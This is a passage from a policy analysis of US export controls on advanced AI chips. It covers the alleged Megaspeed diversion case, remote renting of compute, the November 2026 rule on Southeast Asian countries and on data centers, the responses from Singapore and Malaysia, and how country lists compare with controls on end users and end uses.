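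Singapore brought its own fraud case in early 2025 over servers that had gone on to Malaysia. Fortune (2025) reported that Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the servers might contain Nvidia chips but that the government did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. Because the servers had left Singapore, the government had to ask Malaysia and the United States for help in finding them.

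### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International is a data-center company based in Singapore. According to Tom's Hardware, it used to be part of a Chinese gaming business and quickly became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg reported a gap between the hardware Megaspeed had imported and the data-center capacity it had declared.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the next month, and US agents inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over as lead agency in a criminal investigation.

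In February 2025, Singapore began its own investigation into possible false declarations about server purchases. Tham (2026) reported in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* that Alice Huang received a stern warning for knowingly giving the police inaccurate information, and that Singapore barred her from returning.

On December 8, 2026, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese electronics executive. Prosecutors say he worked on Megaspeed's behalf, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). They allege he financed Megaspeed's purchases of servers containing Nvidia chips, helped arrange their shipment to China and used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. Some of the chips allegedly went to a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military.

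The indictment expanded a case that the department brought in March against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and others (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). Liaw is awaiting trial, and the department describes Chang and Shao as fugitives.

Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, saying in a December 2025 statement that inspections by the bureau, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia over six months had found no evidence of illegal transfers. Nvidia said the claims had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked", according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Both statements came before the December 2026 indictment. If the allegations are true, the company passed several inspections while its chips were going to China. An inspector can count the servers in a building but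 may not know how many others the company has bought through intermediaries.

Singapore's place on the chip lists made the alleged scheme easier, because exporters needed a license to ship there only if they knew that the buyer had a Chinese parent company or planned to send the chips to a restricted country. A false answer from the buyer could be enough to avoid a government review.

### Renting chips without moving them

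A Chinese company can also use advanced chips without importing any. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to train AI models in data centers there and take the finished models home.

An auditor who checked those data centers would have found every chip in the right place. The bureau had also long held that renting was not an export, so the engineers' employer may not have broken any US export rule. Smuggling estimates do not include this use, because they count chips that went to China.

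US officials can pressure a Malaysian data center to stop renting servers to a customer, but they usually have no control over a server that has been smuggled into China. However, the customer can take a trained model out on a hard drive, so ending the rental later does not undo the training.

The bureau narrowed the gap a little in May 2025. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) explains that the bureau warned exporters they might need a license if they knew someone would use the chips to train models for Chinese companies and that those models would support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning did not cover a Chinese company training an ordinary commercial chatbot. In January 2026, when the bureau eased its policy on selling some chips to China, it required the buyers to screen their own remote customers, according to the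 Federal Register.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The bureau announced much broader controls in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed, which may help explain why the Treasury helped write the rule.

Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security says "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement also covers transfers within each country. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in the five countries without this license if the exporter reports the transactions.

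The rule's worldwide control covers data centers that supply more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s) to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. The bureau will consider license applications under this control case by case.

The threshold is far below what a developer needs to train a leading model. At 40 percent of their top speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that the diffusion rule used as its threshold for models. The bureau also wants to limit how Chinese companies run advanced models, which takes less computing power than training them.

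Morrison Foerster described several provisions that make the limit harder to avoid. Data centers count as one if their operators have linked them to share work. The control also applies if an existing data center later starts serving Chinese customers above the limit, even if its current owner had no part in the original sale. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected data centers, but it would have trouble using them together to train a single model.

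The rule controls the chips used to provide rented computing power, but does not redefine renting as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes this as narrowing the bureau's earlier position without completely overturning it. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop.

Suppose an exporter has an order for 1,000 H100s, which together have about 15.8 million TPP. The table shows how the owner, place and customer would affect the license requirement.

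| Data center | Main customer | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| US-owned, in Malaysia | Malaysian bank | No, but the exporter must report |
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | Malaysian bank | Yes, because of the destination |
| US-owned, in Malaysia | Chinese AI developer renting all the chips | Yes, because of the customer |
| Polish-owned, in Poland | Polish bank | No |
| Polish-owned, in Poland | Chinese AI developer renting all the chips | Yes, because of the customer |
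| Polish-owned, in Poland | Chinese online shop using a recommender system | No |

Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster called some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable. That seems fair, since operators had relied on the bureau's earlier interpretation.

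The bureau also warned governments that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and might restrict imports from them, impose new license requirements or downgrade their status in the US export-control system. It could also put the companies involved on the Entity List.

### How Singapore and Malaysia responded

Both governments promised to cooperate, but neither agreed to enforce every American restriction.

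Singapore defended its reputation as a "trusted international business hub" in a statement quoted in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026). Its ministries began talking to affected companies and US officials about the rule's scope, according to *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (Xinhua, 2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore could help the United States check companies in the city-state, as it had with Megaspeed. He said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but would act firmly against companies that used the country to get around them.

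Wong was less worried about chips that are only billed through Singapore. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's reported revenue from chip sales, but only 1 percent of the chips are in use there, according to Tham. Wong said most of the rest never enter the country, because sellers ship them straight from the factory to another destination. The difference therefore does not prove smuggling, but it shows that a billing address is weak evidence of where a chip is. Singapore and the United States agreed to work on practical arrangements for trusted users.

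Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-center operators to comply. He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the treatment of data centers that serve third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). The government planned to notify all 117 approved data-center projects once it had the official requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). With help from customs, it would also review chip shipments for illegal reexports (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

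Two weeks later Johari told parliament that Malaysia did not have the records to do this properly. He asked the United States for the names of the companies importing Nvidia's chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Washington had been asking Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips for more than a year and a half, since at least March 2025, when Fortune reported the request.

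Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would accept US conditions on American companies but would not extend them to Chinese or other foreign investors, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The condition he described would require American companies to export the chips they produce in Malaysia only to the United States. The November rule instead requires licenses to send advanced chips to Malaysia, so he may have been referring to separate terms under negotiation. His position could still cause trouble, because the data-center control also applies to Malaysian-owned and Chinese-owned companies.

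Less is on record about how Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil responded.

### Approved for reactor technology but not for chips

Of the five countries, all but Malaysia are on Appendix A. When the chip rule came out, Singapore had been generally authorized for ordinary reactor technology for only 14 months, and Thailand for only seven. A Thai utility could therefore get an American reactor design more easily than an advanced AI chip.

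The likely buyers of diverted chips and diverted nuclear technology are different, which may explain why the same administration made two decisions that look inconsistent. The main worry about chips is that they will reach China, which already has nuclear weapons and builds its own power reactors. A Chinese company therefore has much less reason to set up a front company in Bangkok to get an ordinary American reactor design than to get a thousand chips.

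The amount of trade also matters. Singapore and Thailand have no nuclear power plants, so the Energy Department can expect few contracts there and read the report on each. Chip exporters, however, send large numbers of servers to Southeast Asia, and a reseller can divide them among many buyers. Appendix A also excludes enrichment technology, which the Khan network sold, so listing Singapore did not make that technology easier to obtain.

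The exemption for American-owned companies suggests that the bureau worries more about buyers and resellers than about the governments of the five countries. If Singapore's government were the danger, chips in an American-owned data center there would be at risk too. The bureau has fewer doubts about who an American company's customers are, and it can punish the parent company at home.

The two decisions would be harder to reconcile if the bureau concluded that one of the four governments was knowingly tolerating evasion, because a government's willingness to keep its promises also matters for reactor technology. The bureau has made no such finding, and for now the two lists mostly measure different risks.

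Malaysia is probably absent from Appendix A because it has had no 123 agreement in force. Its absence is not evidence that the Energy Department shares the bureau's worries about chips.

### Could controls on users and uses replace country lists?

The best argument for replacing country lists is that they delay honest buyers along with smugglers. Requiring licenses for exports to one country may also lead smugglers to route goods through another. The bureau can add that country to the list, but only after it notices the change, and each addition burdens more honest buyers.

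A control on users or uses would avoid diversion through third countries because it would apply to a suspicious buyer in any country. But someone would have to find out who the buyer is and what it will do with the export.

| Type of control | What someone has to check | How a smuggler can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Where the item is going | Ship it to an easier country first |
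| End user | Who owns the buyer, through every parent company | Use a front company or a hidden owner |
| End use | What the buyer and its customers do with the item | Lie at the time of sale, or change the use later |

Karni lied about the end use when he named the hospital in Soweto. The Malaysian company that made centrifuge parts said it had believed they were for the oil industry. In the Megaspeed indictment, prosecutors allege that front companies hid the true buyers. Diversion normally involves false information about the user or the use, so controls that depend on this information cannot be the only defense.

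Exporters would also have to do much of the checking. An exporter breaks an end-use control only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, though this includes being aware that such use is highly probable. The bureau's 2025 guidance encouraged sellers to ask more questions and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Nvidia can afford to investigate its customers, but a small reseller may not have the staff to trace a company's ownership through several countries, and it loses a sale if it finds something wrong.

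Data-center operators have an even harder task under the November rule. They must know who their customers are and add up how much computing power they provide to companies with a parent in Macau or a D:5 country. A customer may be renting the chips to someone else, and checking a chip's location does not show who is using it.

Governments face delays as well. US officials noticed suspicious activity at Megaspeed in 2024, inspected the company in June 2025 and unsealed the indictment of Shao in December 2026. Chips can be outdated by the time a case like this reaches trial.

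A destination license lets officials see an order before the goods leave. They also learn the buyers' names, which Malaysia says it needs, and could share them with Malaysian customs. But licensing delays legitimate companies, and Malaysia's 117 approved projects alone could produce many applications. If the bureau lacks the staff to examine them properly, the license requirement will add paperwork without stopping many smugglers.

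Country lists are therefore worth keeping where there is good evidence of diversion, together with controls on users and uses. They help least when developers rent chips remotely instead of moving them. A Chinese developer can do this in Poland as easily as in Malaysia, so the bureau was right to apply its data-center control worldwide.
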